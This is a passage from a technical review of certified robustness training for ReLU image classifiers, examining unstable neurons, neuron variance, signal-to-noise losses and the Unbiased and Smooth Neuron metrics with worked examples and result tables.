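Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of neurons were unstable in a normally trained network, while most neurons in an IBP-trained network were inactive. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) compared three training methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They classified the neurons using IBP bounds and averaged the share of neurons in each class over all layers and test images.

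| Training method | Unstable | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.18% | 25.6% | 73.2% |
| SABR (IBP on a small box around an attack point) | 3.67% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial | 65.5% | 15.2% | 19.3% |

The difference between adversarial training and the other two methods fits the idea that unstable neurons make certification hard, but part of the difference may come from the bounds. IBP intervals widen quickly in a network that wasn't trained to keep them narrow, so an unknown share of the 65.5% may be neurons that never switch.

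The other two rows don't fit this pattern. SABR had three times IBP's share of unstable neurons, but the same paper lists certified accuracies of 62.84% for SABR and 52.85% for IBP. That IBP result comes from *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), and may describe a different network from the one in the table. The two results may also come from verifiers of different strength, so the ten-point gap is only suggestive.

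Müller and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by varying the size of SABR's box. At full size, SABR is the same as IBP training, and as the box shrinks to a point it becomes adversarial training. They certified the resulting networks on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10. As the box shrank, certified accuracy with MN-BAB, a branch-and-bound verifier, rose and then fell, while certified accuracy with IBP as the verifier dropped quickly.

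If the unstable share rises steadily between the two extremes, as the table suggests, then the network with the fewest unstable neurons isn't the best choice for a strong verifier. A strong verifier can handle some unstable neurons, and less restrictive training makes the network more accurate.

### Unstable neurons and the gap to adversarial training

De Bartolomeis and colleagues, who suspect that unstable neurons make certified training fall behind adversarial training, measured them with the average

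(1 / mn) × (number of neuron–input pairs with l ≤ 0 ≤ u),

where m is the number of neurons and n the number of inputs. They changed three features of the training problem and watched what happened to this number. For the certified side of the comparison they used COAP, which trains on bounds from a linear relaxation.

The first feature was the perturbation budget ε. The gap grew with ε in the CIFAR-10 results for perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The errors are the share of test images the network misclassified under AutoAttack.

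| ε | Adversarial training | COAP | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/255 | 21.7% | 23.3% | 1.6 |
| 18/255 | 24.6% | 31.6% | 7.0 |
| 36/255 | 29.8% | 44.7% | 14.9 |
| 72/255 | 38.6% | 63.0% | 24.4 |

The perturbation set lets an input move by up to ε along any one of k random, mutually perpendicular directions. Increasing k at the same ε makes it more likely that one of these directions points towards the boundary between classes. On CIFAR-10, the gap reached about 15 points on clean images and 5 points on perturbed ones at the largest k.

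They also ran this test on synthetic data with two classes that lie on concentric spheres in ten dimensions, using a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The gap there reached 25 points on clean inputs and 45 on perturbed ones.

The third feature was the data margin, the smallest distance between two points of different classes. This distance is hard to change in a set of photographs, so the experiments varied it only on the spheres, by moving the two radii closer together. Smaller margins widened the gap to as much as 30 points on clean inputs and 35 on perturbed ones.

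The number of unstable neurons and the gap both rose in all three cases. De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the boundary the network must learn. A ReLU network builds a curved boundary from flat pieces, and a larger budget or a smaller margin requires more pieces. With more pieces, and with training points closer to the boundary, more neurons change state somewhere in the perturbation set.

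Two of the three correlations arise partly from how the perturbation sets are defined. Increasing ε or k only adds perturbations to the set. In a fixed network, a neuron that switches within the smaller set also switches within the larger one, so the number of switching neurons can't fall. The weights did change between settings, because each network trained on its own perturbation set, but we would still expect the count to rise even if unstable neurons did no harm to training. The margin experiment avoids this problem because its perturbation set stayed the same, but it also made the task harder, which could increase both the gap and the count.

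De Bartolomeis and colleagues add up the share of unstable neurons over every epoch (one pass through the training data), so their measure describes a whole training run and isn't designed to rank finished networks. A network that starts with many unstable neurons and ends with few can have the same total as one with a moderate number throughout.

Their MNIST results also suggest that the effect of ε depends on the training method. The errors are again measured under AutoAttack, which changes each pixel's value by at most ε.

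| ε | Adversarial training | COAP | FAST-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.5% | 22.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.4 | 32.1% | 80.6% | 10.4% |

COAP fell further behind adversarial training as ε grew, but FAST-IBP, the method of Shi and colleagues, moved further ahead. A larger ε therefore doesn't always put certified training at a disadvantage. Unstable neurons may still explain why COAP fell further behind, since its linear relaxation loses precision only at those neurons.

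De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test their hypothesis by changing only the number of unstable neurons. The Relusplitter benchmark allows a limited version of this test on a trained network. It adds unstable neurons without changing the network's outputs, which isolates their effect on a verifier but can't show their effect on training.

### Why IBP training switches neurons off

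IBP-trained networks have few unstable neurons, but IBP training favours inactive neurons rather than stability in general. If a neuron's pre-activation interval has a radius of 1, the neuron passes the whole radius on to the next layer when it is active and none of it when it is inactive. If the interval runs from −1 to 1, the neuron is unstable, and the ReLU cuts the interval to [0, 1], which has a radius of 0.5. An unstable neuron therefore passes on less uncertainty than an active one with the same input radius.

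Shi and colleagues identified this preference as a cause of poor results in IBP training. They observed that almost all neurons are unstable at the start and that most gradually become active or inactive, with a strong bias towards inactive. The bias was worse when ε rose to its target more quickly. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the classification and blocks the gradients needed to change it, so too many of them reduce the network's capacity. *CTBENCH* also reports sparser activations in certified models.

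Training with linear relaxation should favor inactive neurons less, because the relaxation is exact for active neurons too. Shi and colleagues found that about 19% of neurons were active in a network trained with CROWN-IBP, which mixes in linear relaxation early in training. That share was higher than in their own improved IBP network.

Their main remedy was batch normalisation after every layer. It subtracts the mean from each pre-activation, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The mean and standard deviation are estimated from unperturbed data. Subtracting the mean moves the intervals closer to zero, so fewer of them lie entirely on the negative side. Earlier work on certified training had used batch normalisation in only some layers, or not at all.

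Shi and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with each of the two operations switched on or off to separate their effects. In the table, the unstable share is 100% minus the active and inactive shares, and certified accuracy is 100% minus their verified error.

| Batch normalisation | Active | Inactive | Unstable | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
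| None | 7.37% | 90.57% | 2.06% | 42.64% | 30.09% |
| Subtract mean only | 13.48% | 84.73% | 1.79% | 44.64% | 31.93% |
| Divide by deviation only | 16.94% | 80.40% | 2.66% | 45.59% | 32.22% |
| Both | 21.30% | 75.90% | 2.80% | 48.28% | 34.42% |

Certified accuracy rose by more than four points without any fall in the unstable share. The network with the most unstable neurons had the highest certified accuracy, but the differences in unstable share are too small to establish a trend, because the active and inactive shares varied by 0.2 to 0.8 points between runs. The active share nearly tripled and ranked the four networks in the same order as certified accuracy.

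This doesn't prove that active neurons caused the improvement. Batch normalisation also helps ordinary training, and ordinary accuracy rose by more than certified accuracy did.

Shi and colleagues also added a penalty that balances active and inactive neurons more directly. For each layer, it compares how much the two groups contribute to the mean and variance of the neurons' interval centres. The penalty applies when one group contributes less than half as much as the other. Its weight falls to zero as ε reaches its target, so the final phase of training uses the IBP loss alone.

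Over 160 epochs, the balancing penalty raised certified accuracy from 32.37% to 33.54% in networks that already had full batch normalisation and a new weight initialisation. Over 70 epochs it added only 0.2 points, which is within the spread between runs. The balancing penalty does not target unstable neurons. Adding a second penalty, on the growth of interval widths from layer to layer, raised the 160-epoch result to 34.42%.

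Lyu and colleagues changed the activation function instead. Their ParamRamp function rises like a ReLU but becomes flat again above a point that the network learns. A neuron can then block perturbations while outputting a positive number, not just zero. With IBP used for both training and verification on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, their best version reached 52.16% certified accuracy, compared with 44.81% for a ReLU network from earlier work. ParamRamp adds a parameter for every neuron, which might account for some of the gain, but it also outperformed larger ReLU networks at ε = 8/255.

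### Where the count misleads

A network can have no unstable neurons and still classify images no better than chance. If every weight is zero and one class has the highest bias in the final layer, the network gives the same answer for every image, and a verifier can certify that answer for any ε. On a balanced test set with ten classes, that answer is correct for 10% of the images, so certified accuracy is 10%.

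For this network, the result also depends on whether a neuron with a bound of zero counts as unstable. If the hidden biases are zero, every hidden neuron has l = u = 0. None of these neurons is unstable under the strict definition, which Melis and colleagues also use, but all of them are under De Bartolomeis and colleagues' formula, which includes bounds equal to zero. A trained network rarely has bounds of exactly zero, but the strict definition gives the sensible answer when it does.

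Training can produce networks close to this extreme. On CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 72/255, De Bartolomeis and colleagues report that CROWN-IBP and FAST-IBP each have 90.0% error on both clean and attacked images, the same as a classifier that always chooses one class. Comparisons of unstable neurons therefore need to include ordinary accuracy.

Having few unstable neurons doesn't guarantee robustness either, even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose the input x is 0.1 and can move by 0.2 in either direction, and the margin is relu(x + 1) − 1. The neuron is always active, so the margin equals x. It ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, and the prediction changes when it falls below zero. With no unstable neurons, linear relaxation computes the worst-case margin exactly, but that margin is −0.1, so the network isn't robust at this input.

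A network with an unstable neuron can also be certified. In the two-neuron example at ε = 0.5, one neuron is unstable, but CROWN still proves robustness because the margin is larger than the error that neuron adds.

A fast verifier is guaranteed to decide whether an input is robust only when no neurons are unstable at that input. Otherwise, the number of unstable neurons roughly indicates how difficult the proof will be. An unstable share of 65%, measured with reasonably tight bounds, is a good reason to expect difficulty. A difference between 2% and 4% is a poor basis for choosing a network, because the errors at those neurons, the margin and ordinary accuracy can easily matter more.

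## Does a neuron's variance reveal its worst-case behaviour?

A neuron's variance under random perturbation measures how much its value typically changes, but a certificate depends on the largest possible change. The two are closely related when a single number describes the perturbation, as with a change in brightness. When every pixel can change independently, two neurons with the same variance can differ by a factor of 55 in their largest possible change.

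Researchers can estimate perturbation variance without a verifier. Hu and colleagues draw perturbed inputs x′ uniformly from the perturbation set and compute the neuron's pre-activation z(x′) for each one. If z̄ is the average of these values, the variance is

σ² = the average of (z(x′) − z̄)²,

and its square root σ is the standard deviation. Each draw costs one run of the network, so this works even on networks that are too large to verify. The result applies to one neuron in one trained network, at one input and for one perturbation set, unlike the seed variance that Le and Cao measured across networks.

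### Variance and the on/off state

In the earlier two-neuron example, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Their unperturbed values are 1.8 and 0.2, and each input can move by up to 0.5 in either direction. If each input is drawn uniformly from its range, which has length 1, its variance is 1/12. The inputs move independently, so their variances add, even for the difference z₂. Both neurons therefore have a variance of 1/6 and a standard deviation of about 0.41.

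Yet z₁ lies in [0.8, 2.8] and is always on, while z₂ lies in [−0.8, 1.2] and is off in 32% of random draws. The two ranges are equally wide, but z₂'s is centred much closer to zero. Adding 0.8 to z₂'s bias would make it stable without changing its variance.

Hu and colleagues write that neurons with high variance or instability contribute more to the errors that make verification fail. For linear relaxation, high variance adds to the error only when the neuron is also unstable. By the earlier formula, the largest relaxation error is 0.48 for z₂ and zero for z₁. Doubling ε to 1 raises the error of z₂ to 0.99 and makes z₁ unstable too, with an error of 0.19. More movement makes a neuron harder to relax accurately, but two neurons that move equally far can have very different errors.

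IBP is different, because large movements of z₁ loosen its bounds even while z₁ is stable.

### Random and worst-case movement of a linear neuron

A first-layer neuron computes z = w·x + b, where w is its vector of weights. Suppose each input moves by a random amount δᵢ, drawn independently and uniformly between −ε and ε. Each δᵢ has variance ε²/3, and the neuron moves by the sum of wᵢδᵢ. Multiplying a random number by wᵢ multiplies its variance by wᵢ², and the variances of independent numbers add, so

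σ² = (ε²/3) × (w₁² + w₂² + … ), or σ = ε‖w‖₂ / √3,

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

In the worst case, every input moves by the full ε in whichever direction pushes the neuron further. The movement is then

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … ) = ε‖w‖₁.

Random changes to a neuron's inputs mostly cancel, but worst-case changes all add up, so the gap between their effects grows with the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The table shows neurons connected to some of these inputs with weights of equal size. All have ‖w‖₂ = 1, and ε is 2/255.

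| Inputs read | Standard deviation | Largest movement | Largest movement in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045 | 0.0078 | 1.7 |
| 27 (a 3 × 3 filter over three colours) | 0.0045 | 0.041 | 9 |
| 3,072 | 0.0045 | 0.435 | 96 |

The largest movements in the first and last rows differ by a factor of √3072, or about 55, although the variances are equal.

More sampling barely helps, because even in a million random draws the third neuron's largest movement would be about five standard deviations, which is 5% of its largest possible movement. If its unperturbed pre-activation is −0.2, the worst-case perturbation raises this to 0.235, so the neuron is unstable. But −0.2 is 44 standard deviations below zero, and by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of bounded random numbers, the chance that a random draw turns the neuron on is below 1 in 10^140. The neuron would look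 permanently off in any feasible experiment. An attacker who knows the weights can turn it on immediately by raising each input with a positive weight and lowering the others.

Random draws can prove that a neuron's value varies widely or that the neuron switches on and off, but they can't rule out either. A neuron with standard deviation σ must have a true range at least 2σ wide. A neuron that is on in one draw and off in another certainly switches, so the number of neurons seen to switch is a lower limit on the true number. A verifier's count gives an upper limit.

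### Where variance tracks the worst case

Variance can still rank neurons by their worst-case movement when that movement is much larger than typical movement. If the largest movement were always 50 standard deviations, the neuron with the highest variance would also have the largest worst case. Variance becomes misleading when the ratio of largest movement to standard deviation differs between neurons, and how much it differs depends on the perturbation set. The table gives the formulas for a linear neuron with n inputs, ignoring the minimum and maximum pixel values. Here s is the absolute value of the sum of the neuron's weights.

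| Perturbation set | Standard deviation | Largest movement | Ratio for 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input moves by at most ε | ε‖w‖₂ / √3 | ε‖w‖₁ | 1.7 to 96 |
| Total Euclidean movement at most ε | ε‖w‖₂ / √(n + 2) | ε‖w‖₂ | 55 for every neuron |
| Brightness shifts by at most ε | εs / √3 | εs | 1.7 for every neuron |

For Euclidean perturbations, the gap between a neuron's standard deviation and its worst case is large but the same for every first-layer neuron, so variance ranks these neurons perfectly by worst case. For brightness changes, the gap is also constant, but small. Every pixel shifts by the same amount t, so the neuron moves by t times the sum of its weights, and the worst case is only √3 standard deviations away. The neuron is unstable exactly when its unperturbed value is less than √3σ from zero, so that value and the variance together determine whether it is unstable.

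A contrast change that multiplies every pixel by 1 + t has the same ratio. If brightness and contrast vary independently, the ratio is at most √6, or about 2.4, and for d independent parameters it is at most √(3d). So variance should be most informative for perturbations with few parameters, such as those in Hu and colleagues' keypoint experiments, and least informative when each pixel has its own limit, as in most certification research.

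The range from 1.7 to 96 overstates the problem within a single layer. If a fully connected layer has weights drawn from a normal distribution, as is common at the start of training, nearly all its neurons have a ratio close to 77, so variance ranks them fairly well. Training may then concentrate some neurons' weights on a few inputs and leave other neurons' weights spread out. In a first convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, the ratio can't exceed 9, so using variance to compare neurons is riskier between a convolutional layer and a fully connected one than within either.

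In a convolutional layer, all the neurons in one channel apply the same weights at different positions. If pixel perturbations are independent, the first-layer neurons in a channel have the same variance (except at the image's edge), and this variance is the same for every image. First-layer variance therefore can't explain why one image is harder to certify than another, although which of these neurons are unstable does depend on the image.

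A neuron's variance under one set of perturbations also doesn't determine how far another set can move it. For example, an edge detector has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. If the weights sum to zero, brightness shifts don't move the neuron, so its variance under them is zero. But independent pixel changes can move it as far as they can move any other neuron with the same ‖w‖₁.

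Variance is the most reliable guide to a neuron's worst case when that worst case is easy to compute directly. Under a brightness shift, evaluating a first-layer neuron at both ends of the allowed range gives its exact worst case. Estimating its variance takes more computation and gives less information.

### Deeper layers

Beyond the first layer, ReLUs can make a neuron respond sharply to a small part of the perturbation set. Let a brightness-like parameter t range from −1 to 1, and let a second-layer neuron compute

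g(t) = 10 × relu(t − 0.9).

Suppose t is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and a neuron's output is zero until t reaches 0.9, then rises linearly to 1. Its standard deviation is about 0.13, so its largest movement from its value at t = 0 is nearly eight standard deviations, compared with 1.7 for a linear neuron. Only 5% of random draws have t above 0.9, and twenty draws have a 36% chance of all falling below it.

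Even so, variance still limits the worst case when there is only one parameter. Suppose g never changes faster than K per unit of t and is at some point a distance M from its mean. It can't return to the mean immediately, so it must stay away over a stretch of at least M/K. That stretch alone contributes M³ / (6εK) to the variance, which gives

M³ ≤ 6εKσ².

In the example, K = 10, ε = 1 and σ² is about 0.016, so M is at most 0.99; its true value is 0.975. The Lipschitz constant K alone would allow a distance of up to 10, so most of the precision here comes from the variance. A proof needs a proven limit for K and either the exact value of σ² or a proven upper bound on it, because an estimate from samples could miss the spike that determines the worst case.

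The argument becomes weak when thousands of inputs move independently. A neuron still has to stay away from its mean throughout some region, but that region can be a tiny fraction of the perturbation set. For example, the region where all 3,072 inputs lie in the upper half of their ranges is 1 part in 2^3072 of the set. A neuron could respond strongly there with almost no effect on its variance.

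The variances of single neurons also don't measure how the neurons move together. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1/6 and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference has a variance of 1/3 if their movements are unrelated, as with z₁ and z₂, zero if they always move together, and 2/3 if they always move in opposite directions.

A covariance matrix, which records how every pair of neurons varies together, would keep some of this information. If the inputs to a linear layer with weight matrix W have covariance matrix C, its outputs have covariance matrix WCWᵀ, which can be computed without sampling. Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021) explored this approach for randomized smoothing, where the certificate itself concerns random noise. Even an exact covariance matrix would not be enough for a worst-case guarantee, because extreme movements can be larger than the typical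 ones it describes.

### Variance as a training target

If pixel perturbations are independent, the variances of the first-layer neurons sum to ε²/3 times the sum of the squared weights. Adding these variances to the training loss is therefore equivalent, apart from the constant, to weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small. A gain from penalising variance in that layer might have nothing to do with perturbations, so an experiment would need weight decay of matching strength as a baseline.

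The penalty can also fall without any improvement in the worst case. If a neuron that reads a single pixel value with a weight of 1 is replaced by one that averages all 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of 1/3072, the variance falls by a factor of 3,072. The largest movement is still ε, because the absolute weights of both neurons sum to 1. The averaging neuron is less sensitive to random noise, but its bounds are no tighter.

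Like the relaxation error, variance changes when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's function the same. A simple remedy is to divide the standard deviation by the size of the neuron's unperturbed value. In the two-neuron example, this ratio is 0.23 for z₁ and 2.0 for z₂, so it separates the stable neuron from the unstable one, which variance alone could not do.

### The signal-to-noise losses

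Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Certified Training with Signal-to-Noise Ratio Loss to Decrease Neuron Variance*, introduced neuron variance and neuron stability to study over-regularisation in certified training. They argue that over-regularisation lowers certified robustness, and they propose training losses that act on both neuron variance and neuron stability. The losses adapt the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which measures the strength of a signal relative to noise, by treating a network's unperturbed pre-activations as the signal and their changes under perturbation as the noise.

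A loss on relative movement could plausibly reduce over-regularisation. When IBP training shrinks the weights, it weakens the useful signal too. Shrinking the signal and the movement in proportion doesn't lower a relative loss. Such a loss could favour networks that keep a strong signal while moving less, and their IBP bounds might then need less suppression. This could fail because, as the calculations above show, less typical movement doesn't guarantee narrower bounds.

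Carnegie Mellon University's *Enhancing and Verifying the Robustness of Learning-based Systems*, the page for the Boeing-sponsored project that includes this work, lists training networks to be easier to verify as one of the project's goals. This is reasonable even when the network becomes no more robust.

Hu and colleagues, five of whom also worked on the SNR losses, describe those losses as special cases of their own Unbiased and Smooth Neuron metrics. These metrics average how far a layer's pre-activations move under random perturbations. The SNR losses divide this movement by the size of the unperturbed pre-activations. Hu and colleagues object that the ratio can improve because the denominator grows, even if the movement doesn't shrink.

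Dividing by the size of a whole layer also hides which neurons are close to zero. The two neurons in the example have unperturbed values of 1.8 and 0.2, which form a vector of length 1.81. Changing their biases so that both values are 1.28 leaves the vector's length and the neurons' movement the same, so the relative movement of the layer is unchanged. However, the neuron at 0.2 was unstable, while neither neuron is unstable at 1.28, because each moves by at most 1. A ratio computed separately for each neuron would detect the difference.

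According to Hu and colleagues, the SNR losses mainly address perturbations with a separate limit on each pixel. Random movement is the weakest guide to the worst case for these perturbations. The losses might still work well in convolutional networks, where small filters limit the gap between random and worst-case movement in the first layer. They might also work well if networks with less random movement happen to have smaller weights throughout. Measuring random movement and the width of the verified bounds before and after training would show whether reducing random movement also narrows the bounds.

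Wei and colleagues support their approach with theoretical and empirical analysis, and report that it outperforms existing methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Such comparisons depend heavily on how the baselines are trained and evaluated. Mao and colleagues found that the claimed advantages of recent certified training methods shrank considerably once the older methods were trained on a fair schedule, certified with a fair method and tuned well. Higher certified accuracy also wouldn't show that lower variance caused the improvement, since a new loss changes much else in the network.

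Wei and colleagues also studied adversarial training, where they report "a beneficial correlation between neuron variance and adversarial robustness". They say it led to a better balance between ordinary and robust accuracy than their baselines achieved. This result is easier to reconcile with the mathematics, because adversarial training doesn't require tight bounds. But it is still weak evidence about certified accuracy, which can be close to zero in adversarially trained networks.

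Part of the correlation may also arise because robustness limits variance. If no perturbation can move a class score by more than 0.1, the score's standard deviation under those perturbations can't exceed 0.1, however the network was trained. Hidden neurons in a robust network can still vary widely, because their changes can cancel before they reach the output.

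## How well founded are the Unbiased and Smooth Neuron metrics?

The Unbiased and Smooth Neuron (USN) metrics measure how far a layer's neurons typically move when the input changes. Hu and colleagues propose them as an indicator of certifiable robustness, based on a theorem and an experiment on aircraft photographs. The theorem is correct after some repairs, but its guarantee covers most randomly drawn perturbations and can miss the worst ones. In the experiment, the network described as having the highest USN values certified about as many images as the best pruned network.

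### Semantic perturbations

A semantic perturbation changes an image the way a change in the scene or the camera would. The aircraft task and its perturbations come from Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*. Their network locates fixed points on a parked aircraft, and a second program uses these keypoints to work out the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera. If I is a pixel's value on a scale from 0 to 255, a brightness change b and a contrast change c turn it into

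clip(I + b) and clip(I × (1 + c)),

where clip moves any result outside the scale back to 0 or 255.

Luo and colleagues argue that a separate limit on each pixel is a poor model of real disturbances, because a change in lighting alters all the pixels together.

They give the verifier a simple shape to work with, made up of every blend of the original image and the two images at the ends of the range. The blends reproduce all the intermediate shifts, apart from a small error at pixels that hit the end of the scale. For example, a pixel at 254 becomes 255 whether the shift is 1 or 2, but the blend halfway between the original and the brightest image puts it at 254.5. Blending also works for a person or vehicle appearing near the aircraft, but not for a change of viewpoint. Rotations need other methods, such as the smoothing approach in *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021), which reached 30.4%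 certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30° in either direction.

On the aircraft data, the share of images a verifier certifies depends heavily on how the property is posed. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) compared two methods on one network under brightness shifts of up to 2. They allowed the estimated orientation to be wrong by 5° and the position by 2 to 10 metres, depending on the direction. Their new method, which checks all keypoint errors jointly, certified all 198 images, while an older method that gives each keypoint its own error limit certified none.

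With a fifth of that tolerance, even the joint method certified only 7 of 97 images. The network passed a test with 100 random perturbations on 86 of them. Luo and Liu treat the 86 only as an upper limit on how many images a verifier could certify, but the theorem behind the USN metrics relies on random perturbations for more than that.

### Two measures of movement

Let x₀ be the original image, x a randomly perturbed version of it, and zⱼ the pre-activation of neuron j in some layer. The two metrics for that layer are

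unbiased metric = the average over x of Σⱼ |zⱼ(x) − zⱼ(x₀)|

smooth metric = the average over x of Σⱼ (zⱼ(x) − zⱼ(x₀))².

Low values mean that the neurons stay close to their original values under perturbation. The names come from a neuron's variance σ² and its bias. Bias here means the neuron's average value under perturbation minus its original value, not the bias term that a layer adds to its weighted inputs. Each neuron contributes exactly σ² plus its squared bias to the smooth metric.

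The unbiased metric is an imperfect measure of bias because it averages absolute movement. If a neuron moves by +1 or −1 equally often, its average value doesn't change, so its bias is 0, but its average absolute movement is 1. Average absolute movement equals the size of the bias only when the movement never changes sign.

Sign changes are normal under brightness and contrast shifts, because both can go equally far in either direction. If we ignore clipped pixels, every first-layer neuron has a bias of 0, and its contribution to the unbiased metric under a brightness shift is 0.87 times its standard deviation. So the two metrics carry the same information about each neuron in that layer.

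Hu and colleagues nevertheless give a neuron's contribution to the unbiased metric as its absolute bias when they build their pruning score. The theorem can still hold despite this error, because a neuron's average absolute movement is never smaller than its absolute bias, so a low unbiased metric guarantees a low bias. The error affects the pruning score more seriously, because the score divides by the neuron's contribution.

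### From a layer's movement to the output

The theorem starts from the product bound on the Lipschitz constant, applied to the later layers. If K is the product of the spectral norms of all the layers after layer i, then

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ K × ‖z(x) − z(x₀)‖,

where z is the vector of layer i's pre-activations.

Hu and colleagues' lemma for this bound mistakenly includes the norm of layer i's own weights in its constant. The preceding step of their derivation doesn't contain this factor, and z already reflects it, so deleting it repairs the lemma. As stated, the lemma is looser than necessary when the norm is above 1 and can be false when it's below 1. For example, suppose layer i multiplies its only input by 0.5, the neuron stays on, and the next layer multiplies by 1. Moving the input by 1 moves the output by 0.5, but the lemma's constant would limit the output's movement to 0.5 × 1 × 0.5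 = 0.25.

Now suppose the output may move by at most δ and the layer has d neurons. It is enough for each neuron to move by at most

r = δ / (K√d),

because d movements of size r have a combined Euclidean length of δ/K. The theorem secures this by limiting each neuron's bias and variance. If we give half of r to each, the conditions are

|bias| ≤ r/2 and σ² ≤ αr² / (4d),

where α is the chance of failure we are willing to accept. Dividing r differently would change the constants and nothing else.

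Two standard inequalities complete the proof. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity with variance σ² lies at least a distance t from its average with probability at most σ²/t². Setting t = r/2, each neuron lies at least r/2 from its average with probability at most α/d. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the d neurons does so is no more than the sum of their individual probabilities, which is at most α. This holds even if the neurons are correlated, as neurons that share inputs usually are. So a randomly drawn perturbation keeps the output within δ with probability at least 1 − α.

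Each step is valid, but together they produce a very loose bound. For the earlier two-neuron network with ε = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the conditions guarantee only that at least 95% of perturbations change the margin by no more than 10.3, although no perturbation changes it by more than 1.0. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the two layers gives a tighter bound of 1.41, which holds for every perturbation.

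The loss grows with the layer's width. With 1,000 neurons, α = 0.05, δ = 1 and K = 1, the theorem requires every neuron's standard deviation to be below about 0.0001.

A shorter proof gives a better result. The smooth metric is the average of ‖z(x) − z(x₀)‖², and Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average. It follows directly that the output stays within δ with probability at least 1 − α whenever

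smooth metric ≤ αδ² / K².

In the two-neuron network this reduces 10.3 to 3.7. In a layer of 1,000 neurons with equal variances and no bias, it allows standard deviations 63 times as large as the original conditions do. It also makes the unbiased metric unnecessary, because the smooth metric already contains the squared bias.

### Why 95% of perturbations is not a certificate

A certificate has to cover every perturbation, but a guarantee at 1 − α leaves some out. Suppose brightness can shift by up to 2 in either direction and α is 0.05. A network could fail on every shift above 1.8, which is 5% of the range, and still satisfy the theorem's conclusion. An attacker could then make it fail by brightening the image by more than 1.8.

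Setting α to 0 doesn't solve the problem. The variance condition then requires σ² = 0, and because pre-activations change continuously with the input, a neuron with zero variance is constant across the perturbation set. The theorem would certify only networks in which a whole layer stays constant under perturbation. Real certificates require far less. In the two-neuron example, CROWN proves robustness even though both neurons have a variance of 1/6.

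For brightness alone, the theorem would give a worst-case guarantee if it included the earlier single-parameter bound on how far a neuron can move.

The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, since large movements can cancel in the next layer. Hu and colleagues are concerned that networks with too many neurons make a verifier's bounds loose, but their theorem covers only what the network computes, not the verifier's bounds. It gives a reason to expect that a network with small movements behaves well on typical inputs, but no reason to expect that networks with lower USN values will have higher certified accuracy.

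### Changing the metrics without changing the network

Hu and colleagues are right that the signal-to-noise losses of Wei and colleagues can fall simply because the activations grow. In the two-neuron example, adding 10 to the first neuron's bias term and subtracting 10 from the output makes the neuron's relative movement much smaller but leaves the margin unchanged for every allowed input.

The USN metrics do not divide by the size of the activations. This creates the opposite problem, because the metrics then depend on how the weights are scaled, as the relaxation error and the variance do. If we divide one layer's weights and biases by a positive number c and multiply the next layer's weights by c, the network's function stays the same, but the first layer's unbiased metric falls by a factor of c and its smooth metric by a factor of c².

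| Two-neuron network | Unbiased metric | Smooth metric | IBP bound | CROWN bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Rescaled with c = 10 | 0.067 | 0.0033 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The smooth metric can change by a factor of 100 without changing any of the verifiers' bounds. Comparing raw USN values between two networks can therefore be meaningless unless something fixes the scale of their layers.

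This rescaling symmetry is well known. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) note that earlier bounds on how a network responds to weight changes do not account for it, and they prove a bound that rescaling does not change.

The theorem accounts for rescaling. When the later weights grow by a factor of c, so does K, and the allowance r shrinks to match the smaller movements. Rescaling is a problem for the metrics because they leave K out. Multiplying the unbiased metric by K and the smooth metric by K² would correct for this kind of rescaling, but would also bring in the pessimistic product of norms.

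Hu and colleagues add both metrics to the training loss for the convolutional layers. Rescaling can also reduce this penalty almost to zero without changing the network's predictions or how hard they are to verify. This involves shrinking the first layer's weights and every bias term before the final layer, then enlarging the final layer's weights to compensate. However, the plots from Hu and colleagues suggest that gradient descent didn't find this shortcut.

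### The pruning score

The metrics also determine which parts of the network to remove. Hu and colleagues score each neuron by

(σ² + bias²) / ((bias² + a small constant) × d),

where d is the number of neurons in the layer. The constant prevents division by zero. Within one layer, if the constant is small enough to ignore, the score ranks neurons by

1 + σ² / bias².

In practice they score and remove whole channels, but the calculation is easier to follow for single neurons.

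| Neuron | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared movement | 1 + σ² / bias² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly still | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 101 |
| Moves a lot | 5 | 5 | 50 | 2 |

The second neuron contributes about 500,000 times as much to the smooth metric as the first, but if a high score marks a neuron for removal, the first would be removed.

The score is a ratio, so rescaling a layer doesn't affect it. This removes the weakness of the raw metrics by discarding the size of the movement, so the score measures only how uneven the movement is. That could be useful in some cases. The earlier example of a neuron that stays at zero for 95% of brightness shifts and then rises steeply has a score of about 27, and random sampling tends to miss the worst case for this kind of neuron. But a neuron that moves slightly and equally in both directions has a bias near zero, so it can score far higher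 even though it is harmless.

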